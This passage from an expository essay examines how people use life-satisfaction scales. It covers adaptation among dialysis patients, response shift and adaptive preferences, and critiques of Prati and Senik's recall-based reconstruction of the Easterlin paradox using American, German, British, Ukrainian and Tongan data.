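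The patients made a similar mistake about health. They thought they would have averaged 1.16 if their kidneys had never failed, well above what the healthy people recorded. Riis and colleagues suggest that the patients were imagining the joy of getting well, which someone who has always been healthy doesn't feel.

Patients in this study remembered their week accurately on average, though one might suspect them of putting on a brave face for their families and nurses or remembering their good days best. The controls remembered their week as worse than it had been. *Unraveling fatigue in hemodialysis patients* (2020) compared momentary with retrospective reports and concluded that patients may overstate their fatigue when they look back.

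Only 35% of the eligible patients agreed to take part, but those who declined but filled in a short questionnaire rated their typical mood at 0.74, close to the participants' 0.70. The study could not include patients who had died or given up dialysis. In a later paper, Henry and colleagues knew of only two published studies that had sampled dialysis patients' experience in this way, including this one.

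### Could the patients be grading leniently?

People can mean different things by "very pleasant". Someone who often feels sick, and who spends three days a week among other sick people, might call an afternoon "very pleasant" when a healthy person would call it "slightly pleasant". The palmtop computer removes errors of memory, but not this difference in how people use the scale. If a patient rates too generously at every beep, averaging 40 answers will not correct it. Riis and colleagues concede that they cannot rule this out.

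People do adjust their standards in this way. Schick-Makaroff and colleagues found reports of patients who compared themselves with others in poorer health, or lowered their expectations to avoid disappointment. In *What is perfect health to an 85-year-old* (2005), Ubel and colleagues tested the effect on a scale directly by asking 1,015 Americans in their mid-fifties or older to rate their health from 0 (death) to 100. They randomly varied what 100 meant. The average rating was 66 when it meant perfect health "for a 20-year-old" and 73 when it meant perfect health "for someone your age". The average was also 73 when the question said only "perfect health", so many people seem to have allowed for their age without being told to.

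Ordinary leniency could hide a modest loss of mood in the dialysis patients, but it could hardly hide the much lower mood that the controls predicted. If the patients felt as bad as predicted, they would have to be adding 1.08 points to every answer, calling a slightly unpleasant moment neutral and a neutral one slightly pleasant. The median recalibration in health research is 0.22 standard deviations, or about 0.11 points here. Correcting for that much would widen the gap between the groups from 0.13 to 0.24 points.

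There is also some direct evidence against leniency. Riis and colleagues report that Baron and colleagues (2003) found a larger disagreement between patients and healthy people on scales with well-defined steps. If vague labels caused the disagreement, more precise labels should have reduced it.

In *Are They Really That Happy* (2008), Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues tested for leniency by looking at how people's ratings ordered different conditions. They asked 265 people with lung disease, 366 with diabetes and 456 with neither to rate the quality of life in 25 situations, including both diseases, from 0 to 100. The situations ranged from dandruff to paralysis from the neck down. If diabetes patients were merely lenient, they would also give higher ratings to insomnia, a bad marriage and everything else, so diabetes would keep its place in the order. Any way of reporting that gives higher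 numbers to better states preserves the order, however much it shifts or stretches the scale.

Both groups of patients ranked their own disease higher than people without it did. They rated the other disease no differently from people with neither disease, and their average rating across all the items was also the same. The groups used the same range of the scale, with their lowest ratings averaging 8 or 9 and their highest about 93. Lacey and colleagues concluded that recalibration could not explain why patients rate their conditions higher.

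The test rules out general leniency, but a patient could be lenient about her own disease alone. If she grades diabetes against what people can expect from life with diabetes, but grades insomnia by ordinary standards, diabetes will rise in her ranking too. She may also be better informed. Someone who injects insulin three times a day knows how little the needle hurts, and can rank diabetes higher for that reason without having adapted.

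The patients in this study did rate their own lives lower than the others rated theirs. People with neither disease put their quality of life at 82.7, diabetes patients at 78.5 and lung patients at 73.0. But people with neither disease rated life with the lung condition at only 54.4, which implies a loss of about 28 points, when the actual difference was about 10. Lung disease may not explain all of that actual difference, because the patients were also older and less educated.

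### How completely people adapt

The dialysis study's results fit hedonic adaptation well. The patients' health was much worse than the controls', yet their moods were similar, and neither group foresaw this. But the researchers had no record of patients' moods before the illness, so they could not observe whether mood fell and then recovered. Patients who had been on dialysis longer were no happier than those who had started recently, so any recovery may have come early, perhaps during the years of kidney trouble that often precede dialysis.

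Alternatively, patients may have had less to recover from than healthy people imagine. Patients rated their momentary tiredness the same as controls did (2.1 on a scale from 0 to 6), and their pain slightly but not significantly higher (1.4 against 1.1). If those ratings are accurate, dialysis may be a heavy weekly burden without making most moments of the week unpleasant.

The best-known evidence for adaptation is a 1978 study in which Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman interviewed 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents, and 22 controls. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners' average happiness (4.00) was not significantly different from the controls' (3.82), but the accident victims' average (2.96) was significantly lower. The popular version of the study, in which all three groups ended up about equally happy, is therefore wrong about the accident victims. Their average was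 still above the middle of the scale, which surprised people who expected despair. The study cannot show how far any of the participants had recovered, because nobody had measured their happiness before the win or the accident.

National panel surveys can track adaptation to disability because they question the same people every year, and some of those people become disabled along the way. Oswald and Powdthavee (2008) used a British panel and estimated that people recovered about 30% of the initial loss of life satisfaction after a severe disability and about 50% after a moderate one. Lucas (2007), using the same British panel and a larger German one, found even less recovery. Satisfaction dropped by between 0.4 and 1.27 standard deviations and changed little in the following years. Estimates of adaptation evidently depend on which people count as disabled and how the model treats the years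 after onset.

If people with disabilities gradually become more lenient in their ratings, some of the 30% to 50% recovery may be scale renorming, and the true recovery would be even smaller.

The panels measured satisfaction with life, whereas Riis mainly measured mood, so these results don't necessarily conflict with the dialysis study. Riis's participants also occasionally rated their life as a whole on the palmtop computer, and patients averaged 1.1 and controls 1.3 on a scale from −3 to 3. With 49 people in each group, this comparison can't rule out a loss of half a standard deviation, which is within the range Lucas found. Dialysis patients could therefore be less satisfied with their lives even if their moods are nearly normal.

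### When a patient comes to want different things

A third explanation is reprioritization. If a disabled woman comes to value physical activity less and spiritual pursuits more, her rating may rise because her life really is better, as Lacey and colleagues point out. Subtracting that rise as bias would remove part of what she has achieved. *Implications of response shift for micro-, meso-, and macro-level healthcare decision-making* (Sawatzky, Kwon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from epilepsy. After surgery, patients placed less weight on worry about seizures and more on their social lives. A doctor who overlooked this might prescribe a drug that suppressed seizures but made it harder to see friends.

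A shift in priorities alone has little effect on ratings of momentary mood, because rating how pleasant the last moment was doesn't require weighing friendship against health. New priorities can improve a patient's mood by changing what she does and enjoys, but that improvement is real. Ratings of overall life satisfaction are more sensitive to such a shift, because the respondent has to decide how much each part of her life counts.

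Health researchers call both a change of priorities and a change of scale "response shift". In 2010 Peter Ubel, who had worked on both the dialysis and the ranking studies, proposed with Peeters and Smith that researchers drop the term, because it grouped measurement errors such as recalibration with real causes of a better life. A high score may be accurate when someone has found happiness by changing her values, but it is misleading when she has only changed what she means by "70 out of 100". According to *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic*, a panel of the US National Research Council similarly distinguished true change through adaptation from error through recalibration.

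Sprangers and Schwartz, whose definition of "response shift" Ubel was attacking, agreed that people were using the term too loosely but wanted to keep it. They accepted that a paraplegic man whose rating rises over the years may have a better life, but objected to calling the difference between his two ratings a true change. If his first rating was mostly about what his body could do and his second is partly about his faith, the two ratings measure different things, and subtracting one from the other is misleading. Sprangers and Schwartz saw no need to correct a high rating given on a single occasion.

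They also argued that adaptation and recalibration can happen together. A man with prostate cancer might meet others who are much sicker, judge his own health by a lower standard, and feel more cheerful as a result.

Reeve (2010), in *An opportunity to refine our understanding of "response shift"*, also saw no advantage in dropping a term that had already changed how researchers thought about measuring quality of life over time. Ubel and Smith (2010), in *Why should changing the bathwater have to harm the baby*, answered both replies.

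Sprangers and Schwartz have a good case against subtracting the earlier rating from the later one. If the paraplegic man's rating goes from 5 to 7, the 7 may describe his present life correctly even though "two points better" has no clear meaning. This doesn't mean the 7 is too high, but a reader told that a rating is "affected by response shift" may easily conclude that it is. Later usage has moved partly towards Ubel's position. Sawatzky and colleagues still described response shift as a desired outcome of some treatments, but Sprangers and colleagues, who distinguish adaptation from response shift, advise against this wording.

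### Which view of well-being makes new priorities a bias

Whether a change of priorities distorts a rating depends partly on what the rating is supposed to measure. Philosophers commonly distinguish three views of well-being. On the first, a life goes well to the extent that it feels good. On the second, it goes well if the person gets what they want. On the third, some things, such as health, knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

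Suppose that before her kidneys fail, a woman rates her independence 9 and her friendships 6. She gives independence 70% of the weight and friendships 30%, so her overall rating is 8.1. On dialysis, her independence falls to 3 and her friendships rise to 8. With her old weights, her overall rating would be 4.5. But she now cares more about her friends and gives friendships 70% of the weight, so her overall rating is 6.5.

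If well-being is feeling good, her rating of 6.5 is right as long as her days feel that good. Her new priorities would make it misleading only if they misrepresented how she feels, for example if she told herself and the researchers that independence no longer mattered but missed it every morning. If well-being is getting what one wants, she is at 6.5 by her present wants and at 4.5 by the wants she had when she was healthy. On the third view, her own weights don't determine her well-being. If independence and friendship each deserve half the weight, her well-being fell from 7.5 to 5.5, and her reported fall of 1.6 points understates the loss.

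Suppose instead that only her use of the numbers changes. She feels the same, wants the same things, gets as many of them and has the same goods in her life, but she now answers 7 where she used to answer 6. The extra point is then a measurement error on all three views. Correcting for pure renorming is therefore less controversial than correcting for reprioritization, even though renorming can be just as hard to detect.

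A health service therefore can't leave the choice of correction to its statisticians. Sawatzky and colleagues argue that a government's conception of health should determine whether it adjusts for response shift when deciding which treatments to cover. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), two members of the dialysis team, later asked more broadly what measure of welfare public policy should use. Mood alone is unlikely to be enough. Riis and colleagues point out that people also value meaning, achievement and identity, and may fear illness because it threatens those.

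### The objection from adaptive preferences

If contentment were enough for well-being, we could make people better off by getting them to want less. Jon Elster called this problem sour grapes, after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach aren't worth having. Amartya Sen argued that people who have long been poor may learn to take pleasure in small things, and a government that looked only at their satisfaction would see little reason to help them. Philosophers use the term adaptive preferences for wants that have shrunk to fit a person's limited options. On this argument, a dialysis patient's high rating may be sincere and her mood may be good, but both may depend on her having stopped wanting things that a good life should contain.

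Disability-rights advocates reply that this argument prevents a disabled person's word from ever counting as evidence that her life is good. People believe her when she says her life is bad, but take her saying it is good as a sign of how much she has lowered her hopes. Elizabeth Barnes argued in 2009 that one cannot dismiss disabled people's preferences as adaptive without first assuming that disability is bad for them, which is the point in dispute. Everyone's preferences form under limits, and those limits are not necessarily harmful, as with a short man who never wanted to play professional basketball.

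The dialysis study supports part of this reply. If we set aside the patients' view, we have to rely on someone else's, and the healthy controls were wrong even about whether the average mood on dialysis would be positive or negative. People who have recovered are not obviously better judges. Smith and colleagues (2006) found that former colostomy patients, whose bowels had emptied into a bag through an opening in the abdomen, rated life with a colostomy lower than current patients did. The former patients may have recognized how bad the condition had been, or they may have misremembered it.

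But the reply is more persuasive for deafness than for kidney failure. Many deaf people do not want to hear, and regard deafness as a difference that causes trouble mainly because other people make no allowance for it. Kidney failure is fatal without treatment, and patients would still need dialysis even if other people's attitudes changed.

The patients in Riis's study also do not seem to have stopped wanting health because they could not have it. They believed they would have been much happier with working kidneys, and if anything they overestimated the difference. Their good moods are therefore poor evidence that they would turn down a transplant, or that a health service would be right not to offer one.

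## Flat happiness and rising income in the United States, 1959 to 2008

Real income per person in the United States almost tripled between 1959 and 2008. In surveys from the same years, Americans' average rating of their lives on the Cantril ladder stayed between about 6.4 and 7.5. Richard Easterlin pointed out in 1974 that Americans were not becoming lastingly happier as they got richer, although rich Americans were happier than poor ones. Economists call this the Easterlin paradox.

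As with the nurse's pair of 7s, either adaptation or renorming could explain the flat line.

### What the paradox claims

Easterlin's defenders now state the paradox as a claim about trends across many countries. O'Connor (2026) explains in *The Easterlin Paradox* that richer people and richer countries are happier at any one time, but countries whose incomes grow faster over the long run do not become happier any faster. "Happiness" here means people's judgment of their lives as a whole. A single country where income and happiness both rose is not a counterexample, because income rises almost everywhere over several decades.

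The long run matters because happiness falls in recessions and recovers afterwards. Data that start at the bottom of a recession and end in a boom will show happiness and income rising together. O'Connor therefore wants at least ten years of data, and preferably a full business cycle. For the same reason, Easterlin and O'Connor separated out 13 formerly communist countries whose surveys began only after the collapse and so captured mostly the recovery.

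Their 2022 test used data from up to 123 countries. Even the strongest relationship they found implies that a country would have to grow one percentage point faster every year for about a century to gain one point of happiness. The pattern also holds in poor countries. In Nigeria, for example, income per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, while average life satisfaction fell.

Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers (2008), among the best-known critics, argued that happiness does rise with national income and that breaks in the surveys can hide this. In Japan, for example, the question changed several times, and satisfaction rose within the periods when the wording stayed the same. O'Connor's general reply is that many critics test something other than the long-run trend across countries.

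The average American score was 0.7 points higher in 2008 than in 1959, but Prati and Senik note that the increases coincide with two changes of survey, in the late 1990s and after 2005. There is no clear trend within each of the three surveys, which supports Easterlin's view that happiness stayed flat as income rose.

Most explanations of the paradox involve rising standards, through adaptation or through comparison with other people. Comparison alone could in theory explain both halves of the paradox, since rich people can compare themselves with people who have less, but nobody gains on anybody else when all incomes rise together. Other economists blame the side effects of growth, such as pollution and weaker social ties. Some add that these side effects cause more growth. For instance, a family that no longer trusts its neighbours may buy an alarm system, which adds to national income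 without making the family happier than it was when it trusted them.

O'Connor describes Easterlin's "head start" hypothesis for why rich countries are nevertheless happier. The countries that industrialized first were also the first to introduce job protection and a social safety net, and according to the hypothesis, it was these policies that made people happier.

O'Connor replies only briefly to Prati and Senik, arguing that if rising standards cancelled every gain, happiness could never increase for long, yet in most countries it has increased over extended periods. This is a good answer to the claim that scores cannot move, but it doesn't rule out renorming. A score that rises from 6 to 6.5 can hide part of a larger gain, just as a flat score can hide a smaller one. O'Connor describes adaptation as a change in people's standards, which is equally compatible with renorming.

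A defender of the paradox could reply that happiness, in this literature, is a person's judgment by whatever standard they hold at the time, so there would be no separate satisfaction for the score to misreport. But this reply weakens the paradox, because we could then conclude only that growth does not improve how people judge their lives, not that their lives feel no better.

Renorming also has trouble explaining both halves of the paradox. If people measure their lives against the best life available in their own country, growth would stretch the scale and keep the score flat, but people in rich and poor countries should then report similar scores, and they don't. If everyone used one worldwide standard, scores would be higher in rich countries, but they should also rise in a country that outgrew the others. Adaptation to a national or worldwide standard has the same problem, which is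 why O'Connor needs something like the head start to explain the differences between countries.

### Rebuilding satisfaction from recalled scores

When the psychologist Hadley Cantril introduced his ladder in 1959, he also asked people which step they had stood on five years earlier. Gallup kept asking both questions. Prati and Senik collected 19 American surveys that include both, some from recently digitized archives, and published the results in the *Journal of Public Economics*.

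Prati and Senik apply a then-test to a whole country. They try to measure how far the scale moved between the 1959 and 1964 surveys by comparing how Americans rated 1959 in each one.

They start from the linear reporting function, in which k is the bottom of the scale and d the size of a step. They also allow for a memory error m, the amount by which people underrate their past even when their scale has not changed:

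recalled score = (earlier latent satisfaction − k) / d − m

They set m at 0.12. This leaves two unknowns, k and d, so they calculate the series twice, once for a scale that only stretches (k = 0) and once for a scale that only shifts (d = 1).

The first link in the chain covers 1959 to 1964. In 1959 Americans rated their lives at 6.58 on average. In 1964 they rated their lives five years earlier at 5.92, or 6.04 after the memory correction. If the scale changed only by stretching, one step in 1964 equals 6.58 / 6.04 ≈ 1.09 steps in 1959. The 1964 average of 6.81 would then be 6.81 × 1.09 ≈ 7.42 on the 1959 scale, which makes the reconstructed gain 0.84 points, compared with a reported gain of 0.23.

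If the scale only shifted, it moved up by 6.58 − 6.04 = 0.54 points, and the 1964 score becomes 6.81 + 0.54 = 7.35. Each later link works the same way, with the stretches multiplied together or the shifts added. Prati and Senik group the surveys into ten five-year periods, which gives nine links.

Equation 15 in Prati and Senik's working paper has a sign error. Equation 14, for a stretching scale, adds m to the recalled score, as in the calculation above. A higher recalled score means the scale moved less, so equation 15, for a shifting scale, should subtract 0.12 at every link. The printed equation adds it, which would put 1964 at 7.59. Their table has 7.36, so they evidently used the correct sign in their calculations. By the last period, the printed formula would give about 14.8 instead of their 12.7.

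Their results, in units of the first period's scale, are:

| | 1959–63 | 2004–08, if the scale only stretched | 2004–08, if the scale only shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reported score | 6.59 | 7.11 | 7.11 |
| Average latent satisfaction | 6.59 | 17.21 | 12.68 |
| Worst possible life (step 0) | 0 | 0 | 5.57 |
| Best possible life (step 10) | 10 | 24.20 | 15.57 |

Latent satisfaction rose to about 2.6 times its starting level if the reporting scale stretched (Prati and Senik round this to 2.5), and nearly doubled if the scale shifted. Income per person grew by a factor of about 2.7 over the same periods. On these figures, the Easterlin paradox disappears, at least for the United States.

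But the modern paradox compares countries, so a full answer would have to show that scales stretched or shifted more in countries where incomes grew faster. A long series from one country cannot show that. Gallup dropped the recall question from its World Poll in 2009 and brought it back in 2023, so such a comparison may become possible.

### How much of the American gain to believe

Taken literally, the results are hard to accept. If the scale only shifted, someone who put herself on step 1 in 2008 was about as satisfied as the average American in 1959. If it only stretched, the same is true of someone between steps 2 and 3. Prati and Senik themselves call the assumptions behind their series implausibly extreme, and think that American happiness probably neither doubled nor stayed flat.

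Prati and Senik's method assumes that no adaptation occurs. After the memory correction, they attribute the whole remaining gap between the original and recalled scores to renorming, and they assume that a better life raises latent satisfaction permanently. If both renorming and adaptation took place, latent satisfaction lies somewhere between the reported scores and the reconstructed series, but the data are not enough to determine where.

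The spread of the answers is another reason to doubt a pure stretch. The standard deviation of the reported scores fell from 2.24 in the first period to 1.81 in the last. If each step on the scale had grown to 2.42 times its old size, the standard deviation of latent satisfaction would have risen from 2.24 to about 4.4, so Americans would have become almost twice as unequal in how satisfied they were. That is possible, but recalled scores are weak evidence for such a large change.

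Prati and Senik also tried to use the spread to estimate shift and stretch together. If the scale had stretched, people's recollections of 1959 should lie closer together than their original answers did. The recollections were further apart, which Prati and Senik attribute to random memory errors. The result depends heavily on how large they assume those errors are. With their preferred error variance, the scale stretches to 3.4 times its original size. With half that variance, it shrinks by about a third, and with one and a half times as much, it stretches more than fiftyfold. They rightly trust the simpler method more.

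Errors can also build up along the chain. Random sampling errors matter little because they partly cancel, and would leave the final figure uncertain by perhaps a quarter of a point. But an error in the same direction in every link accumulates over all nine links. If people underrate their past by 0.6 points instead of 0.12, the reconstructed average for 2004–08 is about 8.4 with a shifting scale and 8.7 with a stretching one. If they underrate it by about 0.8 points, the gain since 1959 disappears.

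The working paper's table gives the 1998 average as 7.10 and the recalled score as 5.70, a difference of 1.40, but lists the gap as 0.40. If the listed gap is right and one of the scores is off by a point, the final figure for the stretching scale falls from 17.2 to about 14.7.

### Two weeks as a guide to five years

The memory correction comes from an online survey of 1,627 Americans, who rated their lives on 3 January 2024 and, about two weeks later, rated where they had stood two weeks before. The second rating was 0.12 points lower on average (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.17). Prati and Senik assume that people's lives and scales change little in two weeks, so that the difference measures only faulty memory.

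They then apply the same 0.12 to recollections from five years back, arguing that memory research finds recall becomes less accurate with time but not more biased in one direction. To test this, they asked 557 people in Britain what they had earned one and two years earlier, and compared the answers with what those people had reported at the time. The average error was about the same for both intervals.

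Past income is easier to recall, though, because people can work it out from a payslip or a job title. Someone who can't remember how satisfied she was may rely on a general belief that life gets better. That belief would hardly affect how she rates her life two weeks ago, but it could noticeably lower how she rates her life five years ago. The two-week error also varies by country. In data collected by Farid Anvari, it was 0.13 in Western countries and about 0.45 in South Africa. Prati and Senik advise against using their figure outside the West.

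The 1,627 Americans also answered a direct question about whether their scales had moved over five years. Of these, 42% said their idea of the best possible life had risen, 20% said it had fallen, and the rest saw no change. About half saw no change in their idea of the worst possible life. Only 9% thought both ends had risen, so the answers fit a stretched scale better than one that had shifted upward. But the question included an example of someone whose ideal income rises from $200,000 to $250,000, which may have prompted people to think of higher standards. And a person with a higher ideal may feel less satisfied with what she has, as the adaptation account would predict.

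### What people recall when they rate the past

Easterlin knew that people rate their past satisfaction lower than they did at the time, and he explained this without assuming that the scale had changed. He thought that people asked about their satisfaction five years ago remember what they earned then, rather than how they felt, and judge it by what they want now. Similarly, they expect to be happier in future because they foresee a higher income but not the higher aspirations that will come with it.

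In his simple model, satisfaction is circumstances minus standard, so someone in 1964 who rates 1959 in this way reports her 1959 circumstances minus her 1964 standard. Her 1959 score minus this recollection equals the rise in her standard. If Prati and Senik add that difference to her 1964 score, they get her 1964 circumstances minus her 1959 standard.

On Easterlin's account, the reconstructed series measures how satisfied Americans would have been in 2008 if they had kept the aspirations of 1959. It should rise with income even if nobody felt better. It would therefore not measure latent satisfaction, though it would still be useful for judging whether life improved by an earlier generation's standards.

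Prati and Senik test their series in several ways, using panels that follow individual people. In a German panel from the 1980s, changes in income and life events such as marriage and unemployment explained 1.1% of the yearly variation in reported satisfaction and 1.5% to 2.2% of the variation in reconstructed satisfaction. In a British online panel of 990 people, a longer list of events explained 2.8% of the reported changes and 10% or 11% of the reconstructed ones. The reconstructed changes also agreed better with people's direct answers about whether life had improved.

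These tests favour the reconstruction partly because of how they are designed. If the scale only shifts, a person's reconstructed change is her present score minus her recalled score, with the small memory correction. She gives both scores in one interview, whereas the reported change compares two interviews a year apart and so also reflects her mood at each. A woman who has just been promoted may also reason that she must have been less satisfied before. Her answers would then match her life events closely, as they would if Easterlin were right about recall.

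The British participants were about as sure of their past satisfaction as of their present satisfaction. On a scale from 0 to 100, the ranges they gave averaged 16 points for the past and 17 for the present. But someone who infers her past satisfaction from her old salary could feel just as certain.

Predicting later events is a more convincing test, because events that haven't happened yet can't affect a person's memory, although plans for them, such as a wedding, can. In the German panel, reconstructed changes in satisfaction predicted who would marry or have a child in the following year better than reported changes did. The two measures were about equally good at predicting who would leave unemployment.

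The reconstruction also changes the apparent effect of parenthood on satisfaction. In the German panel, reported satisfaction fell by 0.15 points in the year of a birth, while reconstructed satisfaction rose by 0.20 assuming a stretching scale and by a statistically insignificant 0.05 assuming a shifting one. Prati and Senik suggest that parents become happier but also judge their satisfaction more strictly. But if the memory error is 0.24 instead of 0.12, neither version shows a significant gain, and if it is 0.6, both show a clear loss.

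Reto Odermatt and Alois Stutzer (2019) had already used some of the same German data to study how people adapt to major life events. They found that people mispredict their later satisfaction because they don't foresee adapting. According to Prati and Senik, Odermatt and Stutzer also compared the scores people recalled with their original scores, and concluded that renorming could not fully explain how satisfaction changed after those events. This supports the view that some adaptation is real, though their test also depends on memory.

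### Lockdowns and war

If renorming hides gains when life improves, it should also hide losses when life gets worse. In three quarters of the countries surveyed, reported life satisfaction was no lower in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, than in the three years before.

In 2022, a German panel survey asked people how satisfied they had been in each of several past years. Their average ratings at the time had been 7.61 in 2019 and 7.69 in 2020, but in retrospect they gave 7.17 for 2019 and 6.58 for 2020. Because all the recollections come from one interview, a shift or stretch in the scale between years does not affect the comparison between them. Prati and Senik conclude that people were less satisfied in 2020 but rated their lives more leniently at the time, because the best life they could imagine was no longer as good.

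Easterlin's account of recall fits these answers at least as well. By 2022 people knew 2020 as the year of lockdowns and deaths, and many would have rated it low without remembering how they had felt. The timing of the interviews may also matter, since satisfaction measured between two waves of infection could be higher than the average for the year.

The French statistical office asks people to rate their satisfaction with the present and the previous year in the same survey. In 2020, during the pandemic, both ratings averaged 6.72. Prati and Senik nevertheless report a fall in latent satisfaction, from 6.72 to 6.61 on the 2016 scale. The whole decline comes from their memory correction of 0.12, which they estimated from American respondents.

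A year later, the French rated 2020 at just 5.96. If Prati and Senik are right, the scale moved up by about 0.65 points between 2020 and 2021, and latent satisfaction rose by almost half a point. That would make the second year of the pandemic happier than any earlier year in the series. It seems more likely that people came to remember 2020 as worse than they had rated it at the time.

Ukraine is a stronger case. The average score was 4.66 in 2018 and 4.67 in 2023, more than a year into the full-scale Russian invasion. Ukrainians interviewed in 2023 rated their lives of five years earlier at 6.56, almost two points above the average reported in 2018. Prati and Senik estimate that latent satisfaction in 2023, measured on the 2018 scale, was 3.26 if the scale shrank and 2.66 if it shifted down. That is a loss of 1.4 or 2.0 points that does not appear in the reported scores.

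Ordinary memory error can't explain a gap this large, and people usually underrate the past, but here they rated it higher. Nostalgia for peacetime could explain some of it. The two surveys also interviewed different people, and those who had fled the country by 2023 could take part only in the first. Even so, it is easier to believe that Ukrainians had come to expect less of life than that the war left their satisfaction unchanged.

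### Whether life events now move the score less

All of these results rely on memory, which is their weak point. Harrison (2025), in *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox*, proposes a test that doesn't. If the steps of the scale have grown, an event that reduces satisfaction by as much as before should now lower the score by fewer steps. For example, if losing a job lowers latent satisfaction by 0.9 points, the reported score should fall by only 0.6 on a scale whose steps have become 1.5 times as large.

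Harrison used about 650,000 observations from the German household panel between 1991 and 2022 to study the effects of unemployment, the death of a spouse, separation, a new relationship and moving in with a partner. For each event, Harrison compared the change in people's scores from before to after the event with the change among people who could have experienced it but didn't, and then checked whether the effect had changed since 1991–95.

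The average effect had shrunk by about 35%, compared with about 40% in an earlier draft that used six events. If the 35% decline is due to stretching of the scale alone, a step on the scale is now 1 / 0.65 ≈ 1.5 times as large as in the early 1990s, so latent satisfaction could be about 50% higher than the scores suggest. The scale would then have stretched by 1.5% to 2% a year, close to the 2% a year in Prati and Senik's American series, although the countries and periods differ.

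The test can distinguish a stretching scale from one kind of adaptation. In Easterlin's simple model, a higher standard lowers the score by the same amount before and after a job loss, so it would not produce the decline that Harrison found. For the same reason, the test cannot detect a scale that only shifts.

The conclusion also assumes that the bottom of the scale has stayed where it was. If people's idea of the worst possible life has become worse, the true gain is smaller than 50% and could be zero. Another assumption is that each event affects latent satisfaction as much as it did in 1991, but unemployment may hurt less when a second earner can pay the rent, and separation may hurt less when more people live alone.

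Harrison's preferred model allows the effects to vary with age and with how common an event is in a person's region and age group. This partly accounts for changes in stigma, but not for every way in which life may have become easier to bear. If higher incomes are what stretched the scale, controlling for income as well would remove part of the renorming that Harrison wants to measure.

In the six-event draft, the effects of unemployment, moving in together and a parent's death shrank, while those of a partner's death, separation and a new relationship stayed roughly stable. A stretched scale should shrink all six effects in the same proportion, so the uneven pattern is a reason for caution. The differences could be noise, since the less common events have wide margins of error, but people may also now cope better with some events and not with others.

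Harrison had earlier reached the opposite conclusion in *Some evidence that people aren't getting happier over time*, which used a related method to examine whether the relationship between people's scores and their actions, such as leaving a bad situation, had changed over the years. A reader objected that the relationship between latent satisfaction and such actions may also change, so neither a stable nor a changing pattern reveals what happened to the scale. Harrison withdrew the essay and began work on another related method with the economists Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald. The reader's objection also applies to the shrinking effects of life events, because a smaller drop in the score after a job loss can mean either that each point on the scale covers a larger change in satisfaction or that satisfaction fell less.

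## Asking British panel members whether life is better than a year ago

Researchers can also ask people directly whether they are more satisfied than they used to be. Someone answering this question judges both periods by the standard she holds today, so how strictly she used the numbers last time doesn't matter, but she has to remember how she felt.

The lottery migrants' scores stayed flat after they moved to New Zealand, which shows why it is tempting to ask people directly whether life is better than a year ago. The migrants came from Tonga, which has a quota of 250 places a year. Between 2002 and 2005, about one applicant in ten won a place. About 15% of the winners had not moved by the first survey, some because they lacked the required job offer, and *Miserable Migrants?* (Stillman, Gibson and colleagues, 2012) adjusts its estimates for this.

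Four years after the move, the migrants' household income was about four times what it would have been in Tonga. Their score stayed flat on a ladder with the poorest people on the first step and the rich on the tenth. But when they rated where they had stood before leaving, the men placed themselves on average three quarters of a step below their present position, and the women two thirds of a step below.

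Because the ballot was random, the losers' answers are a good guide to what the migrants would have said if they had stayed. The migrants seem to have rated their old lives lower than they would have rated them at the time. Most of them would presumably have said yes if asked directly, "Are you on a higher step now than you were in Tonga?" But comparing two ratings made years apart, one in each country, could have missed the improvement completely.

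A yes answer would still need interpreting. Stillman and colleagues warn that retrospective questions may be an unreliable guide to change when people's reference points have moved. The ladder also measures wealth, which people may reasonably judge by their rank. Many of the migrants had been nurses, teachers or public servants in Tonga, where they earned more than 73% of workers did. They started in New Zealand as farmhands, janitors and labourers, earning three quarters of the median wage. If they were rating their rank, an unchanged score may even have been too high.

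Compared with the ballot losers, the migrants placed themselves 0.9 steps lower on a ladder of respect and scored 0.8 points lower on a five-point scale of how often they felt happy. But their answers about calm, cheerfulness, nervousness and low spirits improved by about 3 points on a scale from 4 to 20. How often someone felt happy in the past month seems harder to reinterpret than a step on a ladder, so some of the loss was probably real.

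### The same score with a different answer

Interviewers for the British Household Panel Survey put both kinds of question to the same people. From the late 1990s to 2009, with one gap, they asked people every year to rate their satisfaction with life from 1 to 7. They then asked whether people were more satisfied than a year ago, less satisfied or about the same. Prati and Senik (2020), in *Feeling Good or Feeling Better?*, compared the two answers in 111,894 interviews with 20,269 people:

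| | Score had fallen | Score had not changed | Score had risen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said "less satisfied" | 8.3% | 5.4% | 2.8% |
| Said "about the same" | 15.0% | 28.5% | 14.7% |
| Said "more satisfied" | 4.4% | 12.1% | 8.8% |

The two measures agreed in fewer than half of the interviews, but they directly contradicted each other in only 7%. When the score had not changed, nearly four in ten people still said they felt better or worse than a year before.

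Some of those people may have changed too little to move up or down a whole point. Kaiser and Prati (2025), in *Why you should measure subjective changes*, report that in a typical statistical model, doubling someone's income raises the score by less than 0.3 points, and raising it by a full point takes more than a tenfold increase in income. An ordinary pay rise could therefore make a person more satisfied without changing her score, even if she used the scale in the same way as before.

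People with unchanged scores said "more satisfied" more than twice as often as "less satisfied". Rounding alone should produce about as many of one answer as the other, unless life was improving for most of them. Either their lives were improving and they were using the scale more strictly, or they remembered the previous year as worse than it had been.

### Correcting the effects of unemployment and widowhood

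Kaiser (2022) takes the first view in *Using memories to assess the intrapersonal comparability of wellbeing reports* and uses the British answers to estimate how people's use of the scale changes. According to Prati and Senik, he was the first to propose correcting satisfaction scores this way.

We can learn little about one person's scale from her answers, but we can learn more by comparing groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people kept their jobs and answered 5 in both years, and 12 of them say they are less satisfied than a year ago. Of 100 people who lost their jobs and also answered 5 both times, 40 say so. Rounding may explain some of the difference, because people who lost their jobs are more likely to have slipped from the top of the range that counts as a 5 to the bottom. If rounding doesn't explain all of it, and people remember correctly, those who lost their jobs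 probably now give a 5 to a level of satisfaction they would once have called a 4.

Kaiser finds that whatever changes people's latent satisfaction typically changes their use of the scale in the same direction. In the linear reporting function, this means that the bottom of the scale, k, tends to rise when latent satisfaction rises and fall when it falls. With the size of a step fixed at 1, the effect of an event on the score is

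change in reported score = change in h − change in k

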